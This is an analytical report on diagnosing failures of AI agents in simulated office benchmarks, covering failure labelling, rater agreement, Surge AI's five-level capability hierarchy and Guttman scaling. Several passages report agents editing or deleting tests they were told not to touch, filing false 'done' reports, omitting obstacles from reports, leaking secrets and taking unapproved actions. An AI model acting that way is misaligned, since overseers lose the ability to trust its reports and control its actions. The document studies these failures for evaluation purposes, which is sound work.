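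The reader then labels the failure. The label should describe something visible in the trajectory, such as "searched by invoice number only", because a developer can't tell what to fix from a label like "careless". Broader labels make it possible to count similar failures. One simple set is based on the stage of the job where the mistake happened: gathering information, coordinating with people, acting on the records, or reporting. Barres and colleagues instead label whether the agent left work undone, overstepped its authority, or leaked something private. Ritchie and colleagues sort failures by the capability the agent lacked.

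*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into seven categories, and one run can belong to several. Two of the categories are easy to confuse because both can end with the agent editing a file it was told to leave alone. In "catastrophic forgetting", the instruction is still in the text the model receives, but the model ignores it. In "memory limitation", the scaffold has cut the instruction to make room for newer text. A developer can tell which happened by checking what the scaffold sent to the model at that step. If the instruction was missing, the developer can change the scaffold to keep it, but that won't help if the model received the instruction and ignored it.

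### A second reader

Two people can read the same run differently, so a second person should label a sample without seeing the first person's labels. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one label is very common, because two people who both use it most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

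Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two readers sort 50 failures by stage and agree on 40, or 80%. If they would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Two experts labelled 40 failed runs for Wang and colleagues with a kappa of 0.61, so even specialists disagreed fairly often. A model judge and one human reader reached a kappa of 0.84, also on 40 failed runs, and Wang and colleagues then used the judge to label failures on a much larger scale. That level of agreement is good enough for finding the common kinds of failure among thousands of runs. But agreement with one person doesn't show who is right when two people disagree, so a model's labels shouldn't decide an individual case that matters.

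People reading the runs also need the rubric. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs without it and say whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed. When they approved a run despite a failed check, their explanations didn't mention the mistake 47% of the time, and 39% of the time they described what the agent did and called it correct. On all 30 readings of the two workdays in which the television director had made an unapproved offer, they approved the run. A person skimming a run that looks tidy could easily miss such mistakes too.

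### Whose fault was it?

Some failed runs contain no mistake by the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five public tests had scored as failures and found that 23 of them (15.3%) were scored wrongly. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a valid result, and in the other seven the task was broken. At that rate, three or four of the accounts assistant's 24 failures would come from errors in the test.

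The conditions that Barres and colleagues set for a fair check work well as questions about a failed run:

- Could the agent have known what to do?
- Could it have done it with the records and tools it had?
- Does the check fail only the behaviour it is meant to catch?
- Did this run actually put the agent in the intended situation?
- Do the saved records contain enough evidence to decide?

If the accounting program in the invented run could not search by order number or supplier, the agent might have had no way to find invoice 2190, and the reader should label the run a fault in the task. Simulated colleagues can cause failures too. In 23 of CoworkerBench's 798 graded runs (2.9%), they broke their rules in a way that could have affected a check. Leaving out those runs changed no agent's score by more than 0.6 percentage points.

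The tester should read some of the successful runs as well. Human reviewers disagreed with the CoworkerBench judge on eight of 150 runs, and the judge had passed all eight.

### Gathering: too little searching, and too much

Mehta and colleagues picked out three recurring mistakes in how strong models searched Corecraft in February 2026. The first was searching too broadly. When a customer had a problem with a monitor, GPT-5.2 looked for general advice on monitors. It should have opened the customer's order to find out which monitor it was, then searched for articles about that product, but few runs by any model did this. The second mistake was treating a full page of results as the whole list, as GPT-5.2 did with the November orders. The third was settling on the first plausible tool, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it priced a computer.

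The monitor mistake is the least dangerous of the three because the employee can see that the agent has found nothing useful, whereas an incomplete list of orders or a price that is too high looks like a finished answer. Mehta and colleagues give these mistakes as examples but don't say how often each occurred. Newer models also score far higher on Corecraft. But a tester can look for the same signs in any trajectory: a full page of results with no further search, or a single tool used where two could have answered the question.

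Agents can also search too much. *CompanyBench* (Ma, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five years of records from a real financial technology company, including 148 million database rows and millions of chat messages and work tickets. Some agents guessed which database tables to use without reading the documentation. Others used up their search budget looking for an authoritative document that didn't exist, then guessed or gave no answer. Telling agents to search more thoroughly might help the first group, but would probably make the second group's problem worse.

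The agents also added unrequested conditions to simple database queries. For example, an accounts assistant asked to list all unpaid bills might leave out those in dispute because that seemed sensible, and report a total that was too low. The query runs without an error and the result looks normal, so the reader can catch the mistake only by comparing the query with the request.

### Coordinating: the question nobody asks again

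SWE-CoWork, described in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), is useful for studying coordination because the agent must get nearly everything it needs from its colleagues. Each of its 101 assignments comes from a real open-source software project. The agent starts with a handover note of about 200 words, and the requirements are spread across six of its 26 colleagues on average. It has eight hours to collect them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave its own handover note. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average.

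Xuan analysed the runs of Claude Opus 5.5 requirement by requirement. When the agent asked about a requirement, its first question went to the responsible colleague 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The 93% excludes requirements it never asked about, which partly explains the gap. The agent also lost track of questions. Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague asked it to be patient. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a more basic problem, since it sent no messages in a typical run and learned only about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

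So a strong agent can work out whom to ask but forget that it is waiting for an answer. A test that only checked whether the agent contacted the right person would have missed this. The simulated colleagues may have made the problem look worse or better than it would be in an office. GPT-5.6 Terra played all of them, and nobody compared its behaviour with that of real colleagues, some of whom would have sent the answer without a reminder. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour.

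An agent can also coordinate badly by telling people too much. On CoworkerBench's checks of discretion and fairness, the most common failure was to let a secret slip while refusing to reveal it. For example, an agent that has to keep quiet about a colleague's resignation might reply that it can't discuss staffing changes before Friday's announcement. Such slips accounted for 20% of failures on those checks, and 29% among the three strongest configurations. Barres and colleagues used a model to read the transcripts and classify the failures, so these figures are less certain than the scores.

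### Acting: stopping early and going too far

CompanyBench requires agents to deliver their work as an employee would, by posting a summary in Slack, the company's chat program, or filing a ticket in Jira, its work tracker. Ma and colleagues found that models repeatedly stopped after producing the numerical answer, without posting the message or filing the ticket, even when the analysis was correct. On 64 hard tasks with ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 passed every required check in 44.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 35.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely completed a task, usually because it left out these last steps. Turing, the company behind the test, sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in finding gaps, but this one is easy to verify by checking Slack for the message or Jira for the ticket.

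In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 stopped in 49 runs with part of the assignment unfinished. Of the failed software tests that could be traced to a particular requirement, 56% failed because the agent had learned the requirement but didn't implement it correctly. Testers should therefore check what the agent knew before blaming a failure on its questioning.

Agents also do things they have been told not to do. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments banned changes to the project's existing tests, but agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. An agent that edits a test can make faulty code pass it. Newer models may behave better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), those two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did.

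### Reporting: "done" when it isn't

A false completion report is an agent's statement that work is done when part of it is missing or wrong. It can turn a small mistake into a serious one, because the person who reads it stops looking for errors.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test in which this was almost the only problem left. Agents edited documents, spreadsheets and presentations in the browser versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, seeing only screenshots and using only clicks and keystrokes. Code then checked the saved files item by item. The best three models scored 98% on the 52 tasks. But of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without any caveats. The prompt had told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete.

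The 87% figure covers only attempts that lost points, so it isn't the share of all completion reports that were false. Nor does it mean that the agents were hiding anything, since an agent that reads 85 as 35 and types 35 has no reason to doubt its work. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and it scored 100% on the other 50.

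Among genuine failures in the five older tests, by contrast, Qian found that poor planning and poor checking outnumbered mistakes in operating the screen. The browser tasks had short briefs that needed little planning, so reading errors made up a larger share of their genuine failures. An accounts assistant that works from scanned invoices could misread them and also plan or check its work poorly.

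The reports are less reliable on larger jobs. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) offers an explanation from another test, in which coding agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. Asking the agents to review the code didn't help much either. When they judged whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

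OpenAI reports a different kind of omission. In two of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This deserves its own label because the agent's trajectory shows that it met the problem and left it out, whereas an agent that misreads a number doesn't know its report is wrong. The accounts assistant's final report belongs under the same label, because the buyer had just written that the bill looked familiar.

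### Why long jobs break

Wang and colleagues studied how task length affects failure, measuring length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete a task. Buying headphones under a price limit on a website has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. They lengthened tasks by adding required steps or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

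Success rates stayed fairly stable as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply, much sooner on websites than on databases. Planning mistakes and lost or ignored instructions made up more of the failures on longer tasks. Early planning mistakes do the most damage because every later step depends on them. In one database example, an agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data, so if the copying fails, it can no longer complete the task. In another example, an email agent is told never to answer outsiders, but after hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answers one who asks politely.

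Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve this. Their experiment can't support a claim that broad, because the two models they compared were not the largest and are no longer recent. But the experiment does give the tester a reason to look closely at the first few decisions in a long trajectory and at any instruction that applies to the whole job.

Mistakes can also spread from one task to the next. Gupta gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests given separately, but 51% in chains. Gupta traces the difference to undetected mistakes. Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often, and agents rarely found the original fault later. Agent code that someone had checked was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

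If the accounts assistant files one invoice under the wrong supplier and then gets that supplier's balance, payment reminder and monthly summary wrong, the tester should record one mistake with three consequences. Recording four separate mistakes would make the agent look worse at arithmetic and writing than it is.

### What a retry, a checklist or better instructions can repair

A retry can repair a failure that varies from run to run. For four models in the browser test, between 29% and 54% of losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so retrying could not recover them. Retrying could recover some of the other losses, but only if somebody knew which attempt was right, and the agents' own reports rarely showed that. Outside feedback works better than a blind retry. When Gupta told agents that a request had failed and gave them one round to repair it, completion in chains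 rose from 51% to 59%, which still left about two in five requests unfinished. A repaired mistake no longer harmed the requests that followed.

A retry can't fix a failure if the agent has already done something it can't undo. Running the advertiser task again, for example, would only send the advertiser a second email. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 32 CoworkerBench tasks in some of its three runs but not in all. In half of those tasks, a failing run included something the agent was forbidden to do.

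Checklists suit the actions that agents skip. Before the scaffold lets a CompanyBench agent finish, it could look for the Slack message and the Jira ticket and send the agent back if either is missing. A list of unanswered questions, with a time to ask each one again, could address the 153 forgotten follow-ups in SWE-CoWork. Neither study tried these repairs, but both failures are omissions that code can detect. Code should tick the boxes instead of the agent, because Opus 5.5 would have ticked 255 requirements that failed, and an agent that has misread a number will confirm that it entered the number it read.

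Better instructions help when the agent has the information and only needs to use it differently. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the number of obstacles it failed to mention. Instructions help much less when the work is too hard for the agent. Even with the complete requirements, GPT-6 Astra finished only eight of Xuan's 101 assignments, although it passed almost 79% of the tests.

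This result partly reflects the strict scoring, since one failed test fails the whole assignment. The requirements improved the work, but not enough to finish it. Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, found much the same when coding agents took over existing projects. With the full history of a project, the agents delivered everything required in 4.95% of cases, and with a correct list of requirements they did so in 8.11%. With that list, the software could still be built in 96% of cases and its old functions still worked in 91%, so the agents mostly failed by not adding what the new request called for, rather than by breaking the project.

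More reasoning has a similarly uneven effect. For the nine models that Barres and colleagues ran at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. If an action must never happen, blocking it in the software is safer than asking the agent to reason more. For example, the accounting program could reject any approval while a question to the buyer is still open. The tester would then have to run the tasks again, because the rule could cause new failures, such as an agent that stops asking buyers questions so that it can approve invoices sooner.

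## The five-level ordering of agent capabilities

After sorting an agent's failures by cause, a tester still has to decide which cause to deal with first. Ritchie and colleagues think the causes follow an order. In their runs, the weakest models misused tools or had no workable plan. Better models avoided those problems but ignored surprises or lost track of facts, and the best ones mostly failed at common sense. They used this pattern to define five capability levels. Surge AI, their employer, published a first version on 3 November 2025, and the paper followed in January 2026.

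| Level | What the agent has to do | Models that struggled here in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Call a tool with the right arguments, read the result and use it | GPT-4o, Mistral Medium, Nova 1 Pro |
| 2. Planning and goal formation | Break a task into smaller goals and carry out a plan with several steps | The same three |
| 3. Adaptability | Notice that an approach has failed and change it | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max |
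| 4. Groundedness | Keep to the facts of the situation without inventing any or losing track | Kimi K2 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Infer what nobody has spelled out, and settle ambiguous cases sensibly | GPT-5 |

The paper's diagram also labels the levels. Tool use alone makes a "chatbot with tool access", planning and adaptability make a weak agent, groundedness makes a strong agent, and common sense is "human-level". The "human-level" label is imprecise because Ritchie and colleagues report no human scores on their tasks, and people can do badly on office tests, as they did on OmegaUse-OfficeVal.

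### The experiment behind the levels

The models worked as customer support agents in Corecraft on 150 tasks, which ranged from counting the July refunds to sorting out the incompatible gaming computer. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues left out Corecraft's tasks in which the agent only helps a person with part of a job, so every agent had to do the whole task alone.

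Each model received the same instructions and tool descriptions and could make any number of tool calls before its final reply. The models ran with default settings, although the paper lists GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and gives no such setting for the others. A model judge graded the runs against human-written rubrics. Expert reviewers read the failed runs and sorted them by type of failure.

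The levels were derived from this sorting, so the tasks themselves don't have levels. One agent can fail a task by misusing a tool, and another can fail the same task by misunderstanding the customer.

The first round covered the nine models in the table above. In December 2025, Ritchie and colleagues added four that had just come out, including Claude Opus 4.5. The paper gives exact scores for these pairs:

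| Newer model | Tasks completed | Older model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | GPT-5 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 27% | Nova 1 Pro | 4% |

With 150 tasks, the four-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 17 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which contradicts the paper's claim that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat all the others by more than ten points. The claim does seem to hold if one counts only the newest model from each company.

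These scores are out of date. In April 2026, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* still ranked GPT-5.2 first on Corecraft, with 42.6% at its highest reasoning setting. By late November, Surge AI listed six models above 70%. The later scores can't be compared directly with those in the January paper, but no model in the experiment is near the top today. The examples are still useful because they show what each kind of failure looks like in a trajectory.

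### Tool use: "gold" as a customer ID

In one task, the agent had to find the customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tier who had outstanding high-priority support tickets. The tier is in the customer's record and the priority is in the ticket, so the agent has to search both. With an invented customer ID, the correct calls look roughly like this:

```
searchCustomers(loyaltyTier=["gold", "platinum"])
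→ a list of customers, including cust-041

searchTickets(customer_id="cust-041", priority="high")
→ that customer's high-priority tickets
```

The agent repeats the ticket search for the other customers and leaves out any tickets that are already closed.

Nova 1 Pro skipped the customer search, went straight to the tickets and entered "gold" as the customer ID. GPT-4o found the right customers but then entered "high" as the ticket's status, although the tool had a separate priority field. According to Surge AI, Mistral Medium put a list into the customer ID field, which accepts only a single piece of text.

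None of these mistakes has much to do with customer support. The tool descriptions contained everything the models needed, and a new employee who had never heard of a loyalty tier could have filled in the fields correctly. These mistakes are also the easiest failures to find in a log. An ID that belongs to no customer produces an error message if the ticket search rejects it, but if the search returns an empty list instead, the agent may report that no gold customer has an urgent problem.

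### Planning: the recalled motherboard

The SkyForge X670E Pro, a motherboard, has been recalled by its maker, and an employee wants the names of customers who ordered one in August 2025. The request covers orders with the status fulfilled, paid or pending. The order search needs the product's ID, which the employee didn't give, so the agent has to work in this order:

1. Search the products for "SkyForge X670E Pro" and note its ID.
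2. Search the August orders for that ID, covering all three statuses.
3. List the customers who placed those orders.

Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium started at step 2 and entered the product's name where its ID belonged. Surge AI suggests that they picked the tool most likely to produce the final answer and forced the information they had into whichever field seemed to fit, though it notes that nobody can know exactly what the models were "thinking".

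GPT-4o did better. It looked up the ID and searched the fulfilled orders, but left out the paid and pending ones. This is arguably the worse outcome for the shop, because a partial list looks like a complete one. The missing customers may also have been the easiest to protect, since the shop could probably have held back any boards it hadn't sent.

In both runs the agent lacked an ID and skipped the search that would have supplied it, so it is hard to see why entering a product name in the ID field counts as a planning failure but entering "gold" counts as a tool failure. The original post treats tool use and planning as one foundation, which avoids this problem. To do even simple jobs, a model has to divide the task into small goals, choose a tool for each, fill in the arguments and follow the plan without forgetting anything. Surge AI calls models that can't do this reliably "chatbots with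 access to tools".

### Adaptability: a missing space

A customer, Penny Whitcomb, wants a new graphics card and usually buys from Vortex Labs. She asks whether two cards, the RX820L and the RX780, would work with the parts from her last order, and what she would pay for each. The agent must look up her customer record to get her ID and her loyalty tier, which determines her prices. It must then find her last order, look up both cards in the catalogue, and check their compatibility with her parts.

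Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max all planned this correctly. When they looked for the cards, they filtered the catalogue by the brand "Vortex Labs". The catalogue spells it "VortexLabs", without a space, so the search found nothing. All three reported that the shop didn't carry the cards.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, reasoned that it was odd, and searched by product name instead of by brand.

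Surge AI blames the models for believing the empty result, rather than for not knowing about the missing space. Penny had named two particular cards from a brand she often bought, so a faulty search was more likely than a missing product.

This failure wouldn't happen in a shop whose search ignores spaces, and fixing the search is probably cheaper than buying a more adaptable model. But a company can only fix the mismatches it knows about. Its suppliers may already spell the same name three different ways, and someone will eventually introduce another spelling.

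Ritchie and colleagues found that adaptability sharply separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. They say the stronger models adapted consistently, which was true of the runs they describe. But in Surge AI's February 2026 runs, even Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 kept repeating overly specific searches for help articles.

### Groundedness: the right week in the wrong year

The system prompt gave the date as 15 September 2025, and Kimi K2 Turbo had to find the orders from 25 to 31 August. It should have searched with both dates in 2025 and then checked the dates of the orders returned. Instead, it searched the same week of 2024 and gave the year as 2025 in its reply.

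An employee who read only the reply would have seen the right dates next to the wrong orders. The tool call shows the mistake, so anyone grading or supervising the agent has to check the call or compare the orders with the records. Surge AI reports that Kimi often got the year wrong, even though it planned and adapted better than Qwen3-Max and the Gemini models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with groundedness too. In one run, it was looking for customers whose orders from before 30 September hadn't shipped. It found one such order, then searched for the buyer using an email address it had made up. The search failed, and Claude found another way to look up the customer.

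Ritchie and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptability can partly make up for a lack of groundedness. But it can do so only when something goes visibly wrong. If the invented address had belonged to another customer, the search would have succeeded and Claude would have had no reason to try again.

Claude made another mistake when it had to report the priority of some support tickets. It correctly searched for those with normal priority, but in its reply it listed two of them as high priority. It then listed the same two under normal priority, with a remark that they already appeared under high. Because Claude made the mistake while writing up the results, after the search was done, it got no error message to warn it.

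### Common sense: a refund for a parcel that had arrived

GPT-5 had to decide which support tickets in the category "other" belonged under "returns". It searched correctly and retrieved every relevant ticket. In one, a parent asked for a refund because their son had used their card without permission. The parent had only found out when "the package showed up a few hours ago".

GPT-5 missed an inference when it left this ticket out. A customer who wants a refund may want to cancel an order or return it, but it is too late to cancel once the parcel has arrived, so Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the ticket is unambiguously a return.

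Most clerks would probably agree, but "unambiguously" is too strong. The parent never offers to send anything back, and a shop might treat a purchase made without the cardholder's permission as a payment dispute. A written definition of a return would settle the question. Without one, the grader partly tests whether the agent shares the task author's idea of common sense. That problem hardly arises with "gold" as a customer ID.

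Another task was to find customers who were likely to be gamers, with the suggestion to look for people who had bought graphics cards, ready-built computers with graphics cards, or products that mentioned gaming. The sensible route was to find those products in the catalogue first and then search for August orders that contained them. GPT-5 and Claude instead went through all the August orders one day at a time to stay below the limit on search results. They then looked up some of the products, choosing those whose IDs contained words such as "gaming".

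Going day by day was a slow but sound way around the limit. The real weakness was guessing from the IDs, which would have missed a gaming product with an uninformative ID. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a failure of common sense in choosing a strategy, but it could just as well be called poor planning.

### Was Sarah Kim asking for a new name?

In the most debatable example, a customer asks for the best graphics card under $900 and for its price and specifications. The message ends, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim."

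GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name on the account. Surge AI says the customer was identifying herself. The agent should have looked up Sarah Kim, found her loyalty tier and quoted her own price. GPT-5 found the product but answered her price question with general information about the shop's policy. The January paper also says that this reading led GPT-5 to attempt an unnecessary change to the account.

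People often say "should be set to" about a setting they want someone to change, so the reading had some basis. But the phrase can also express an expectation, as in "the key should be under the mat", and the sentence alone doesn't show which she meant. Surge AI accepts this but argues that the context does. The customer had given no other details that could be used to find her, and the rest of her message had to do with her loyalty tier but not with a name change. A search would also have found an existing customer called Sarah Kim.

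The strongest part of the argument is that GPT-5 needed to search for the account under either reading. It couldn't change the name on an account it hadn't found, and it had only the name to search with. Once it found an account already under "Sarah Kim", there would have been nothing to change. GPT-5's first guess was understandable, but it could easily have checked the guess with a search and didn't.

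A human clerk might have asked her. In this experiment, a question would have been the agent's final reply and ended the run, so the task could not reward asking. In a real shop, asking may well be the best response to such a message, especially before the agent changes anything.

### What the levels are for

Ritchie and colleagues offer the hierarchy mainly as a diagnostic aid. They report that weak models failed mostly at tool use and planning, models in the middle failed at many levels, and the strongest models failed mostly at groundedness and common sense. They leave a count of failures at each level to future work.

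A failure at one level can hide a weakness at another. An agent that can't find the support tickets never has to decide which of them are returns, so it may have poor common sense that the test doesn't reveal. Suppose ten of the accounts assistant's 24 failures come from misused tools, and a developer fixes the tools. The assistant probably won't complete all ten tasks, since some of those runs will get further and then fail for another reason. The tester should rerun the tasks after the repair and sort the new failures before promising a higher score.

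Failures at different levels also need different fixes. Ritchie and colleagues suggest more training examples of tool calls for models that misuse tools. Planning can improve when the scaffold gets the model to reason step by step, while common sense may need something broader. A company that buys its model can't retrain it, but knowing which level failed still helps it choose a fix. It can rewrite a confusing tool description in an afternoon, but it may have to replace a model that keeps misunderstanding customers.

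They also suggest that developers train agents to be reliable at the lower levels before working on the higher ones, but they didn't test this order. To support targeted training, they cite the gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Pro over their predecessors, but the scores don't show what Google and Amazon changed or which kinds of failure became rarer.

A month later, Mehta and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the hierarchy, trained a model on Corecraft. They picked the 1,000 training tasks at random and described no stages. The model got better at several things in the same pass. It carried out the steps of a compatibility check in the right order, applied a 30-day limit correctly when searching for orders, and wrote customer emails that included the next steps. Mehta and colleagues think a mixture of easy and hard tasks may have helped, which is an argument for variety but is little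 evidence about sequence.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in this advice. Its *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers ready-made environments for training agents to do office work, and some customers pay only if their models improve. Surge AI also builds environments to order. This business benefits from a framework in which models lack skills that practice in such environments might supply. That doesn't make the framework wrong, and readers can check the published examples, but Surge AI chose which ones to publish.

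Ritchie and colleagues' boldest claim is that a model proficient at levels 3 and 4 may be fit for use with appropriate human oversight, even if its common sense is limited. They recommend that the agent hand ambiguous cases to a person, because even the best model failed about 40% of the tasks. They also cite a survey in which companies already kept their agents under tight control.

Such a handover works only if the agent recognises that a case is ambiguous. GPT-5 evidently didn't stop to ask what Sarah Kim meant, so a rule about ambiguous requests would probably not have caught that case. A supervisor who read only Kimi's reply about the August orders would also have missed the problem. At these levels, supervisors have to check the tool calls too, and the company needs its own rules for which requests go to a person.

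The claim also rests on one job in one fictional shop. Corecraft can support recruiting, marketing and social media work too, but Ritchie and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model that is strong at level 4 in customer support is equally strong in those jobs.

In the original post, Surge AI calls the hierarchy "only a first approximation" and says that the capabilities overlap, reinforce one another and develop in parallel rather than one level at a time. A model can also be proficient at a level and still sometimes fail there. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, occasionally made mistakes with basic tools.

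### Why common sense isn't simply the next step

The original post begins with a pyramid that has common sense at the top. Near the end, after describing GPT-5's failures, Surge AI admits that this picture probably wasn't quite accurate. A model that has mastered the four lower levels has only reached the point where people can sensibly begin to judge its common sense, and is still more than one step away from working like a person.

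Common sense has a less clear target than the other levels. A tester can check whether a tool call fits the tool's description, or whether a search uses the right year. Surge AI describes common sense as the ability to reason sensibly about situations that are new to the model. No list of tasks can cover all such situations, so an agent that passes every common-sense task in a test may still fail on an unusual request. Surge AI leaves open whether common sense is a set of skills that developers can train or something that emerges from large amounts of realistic practice.

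In the January paper, Ritchie and colleagues keep common sense as level 5 but begin to break it into three ingredients: knowledge of the world, inference from context, and the ability to prefer a sensible reading over a literal one that makes no sense. Their example of world knowledge is that email addresses can follow predictable patterns, yet they count Claude's made-up email address as a failure of groundedness. These positions are compatible, because a guess is useful as long as the agent treats it as a guess and checks the result. Anyone sorting runs by level would need to write that rule down, or two readers will label the same guess differently.

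Surge AI's later writing relies less on a single ordering. In August 2026, Surge AI still described useful intelligence as layered, with instructions and context at the bottom and judgement nearer the top. But it also observed that basic and advanced abilities don't necessarily improve together, since models could solve research-level mathematics and still miss a constraint in an email.

In the same month, Surge AI described agent failures without ranking them. It had trained a Qwen model on office tasks and compared runs from before and after training. In this account, an agent repeatedly sets a goal, acts, looks at the result, updates its picture of the situation and checks whether it has finished. It can fail in four ways, by choosing the wrong goal, building a poor picture of the situation, losing sight of the larger goal while working on a smaller one, or not checking its work properly.

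In one run, the untrained model had to work out how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. It divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100% and carried on. This looks like a lapse of common sense, which is level 5 on the January list, but in August Surge AI classified it as choosing the wrong goal.

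## Testing whether the ordering holds

The order of the five levels matters when someone relies on it, for example by training tool use before anything else, or by assuming that an agent with good common sense must also plan well. It doesn't matter to a tester who only uses the levels to name an agent's failures. Surge AI's original post called the levels skills that models need "before they can operate coherently in open-ended environments". In the company's later paper, Ritchie and colleagues present them more cautiously, as a diagnostic aid.

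### Three meanings of an ordering

| Claim | What it means | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of difficulty | Agents that fail at a low level also fail at the higher ones | Many agents' results on a separate test of each skill |
| Order of dependence | An agent can't use or learn a higher skill without the lower ones | Repairing a lower skill and seeing what happens to the higher ones |
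| Order of work | Developers should train the levels in turn, and companies should permit more as an agent climbs | Training one model in several different orders, and comparing agents' levels with their results on the job |

One capability can be harder than another without depending on it. Almost everyone who can name the capital of Mongolia can also name the capital of France, but nobody has to learn about Paris before learning about Ulaanbaatar. Even when one capability does depend on another, they don't always have to be developed one after the other. Children need letters to read words, yet many learn both at once from the same books.

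Dependence is often obvious within a single run, since an agent that can't find the support tickets can't sort them. But it might sort them perfectly if someone gave it the tickets.

### A Guttman scale

A Guttman scale is the strictest version of an order of difficulty, a set of tests in which passing a harder test implies passing every easier one. In the invented results below, six agents take a separate test of each skill, and an agent passes a test if it completes at least 80% of the tasks.

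| Agent | Tool use | Planning | Adaptability | Groundedness | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Without agent D, the results would form a perfect scale, and you could tell from the number of tests an agent passed which ones it had passed. Agent D doesn't fit because it passed groundedness but failed adaptability. Swapping those two columns would make D fit, but then C wouldn't. These results therefore give no reason to put either skill above the other.

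The problem barely lowers the coefficient of reproducibility, a traditional measure of fit. Changing one of the 30 results would make the scale perfect, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97, and by convention anything above 0.90 is good. The coefficient is high partly because some tests are so easy or so hard that they can hardly produce a misfit. For example, all six agents pass the tool use test, so no agent can fail it and pass a harder one.

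A better measure compares the number of reversals with the number that chance would produce. A reversal is a pair of tests in which an agent fails the easier one and passes the harder one:

H = 1 − (observed reversals ÷ reversals expected by chance)

The table contains one reversal. If each test had the same number of passes but results on different tests were unrelated, there would be about 3.7 reversals on average, so H is 1 − 1/3.7, or about 0.73. Researchers usually call a scale strong when H is above 0.5, but six agents are far too few to rely on.

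Even a high H from many agents would support only an order of difficulty. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, which is enough to make results on different tests correlate. The order also depends on which tasks the tester picks. Filling in a tool call with twenty nested fields may well be harder than seeing that a customer can't cancel a parcel that has already arrived. A tester who says that common sense is harder than tool use has to specify which common-sense tasks and which tool calls.

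### Why failures would seem to climb anyway

Ritchie and colleagues had reviewers read failed runs of whole tasks and sort them by type of failure. They didn't test each skill separately, and their method can make the skills appear ordered when they aren't.

Suppose a task needs five skills one after another, all equally hard, and the agent has the same chance p of getting each one right. The run fails as soon as one skill breaks, and the reader charges the failure to that skill. The share of failures charged to level k is then:

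share at level k = pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p⁵)

| | Agent with 60% on every skill | Agent with 90% on every skill |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at level 1 | 43% | 24% |
| Failures at level 2 | 26% | 22% |
| Failures at level 3 | 16% | 20% |
| Failures at level 4 | 9% | 18% |
| Failures at level 5 | 6% | 16% |
| Tasks completed | 8% | 59% |

Each agent is equally good at all five skills, even though the weak one appears to struggle with tools and planning and the strong one appears to have moved on to harder problems. The weak agent rarely fails at level 5 because it rarely gets that far. It completes 8% of tasks and the strong agent completes 59%, which is close to the extremes in the Surge AI study, where Nova 1 Pro completed 4% and GPT-5.2 completed 61%.

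Ritchie and colleagues describe this mechanism themselves, writing that weak models rarely reached tasks in which common sense was the main obstacle, because they failed earlier. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the weak models' common sense.

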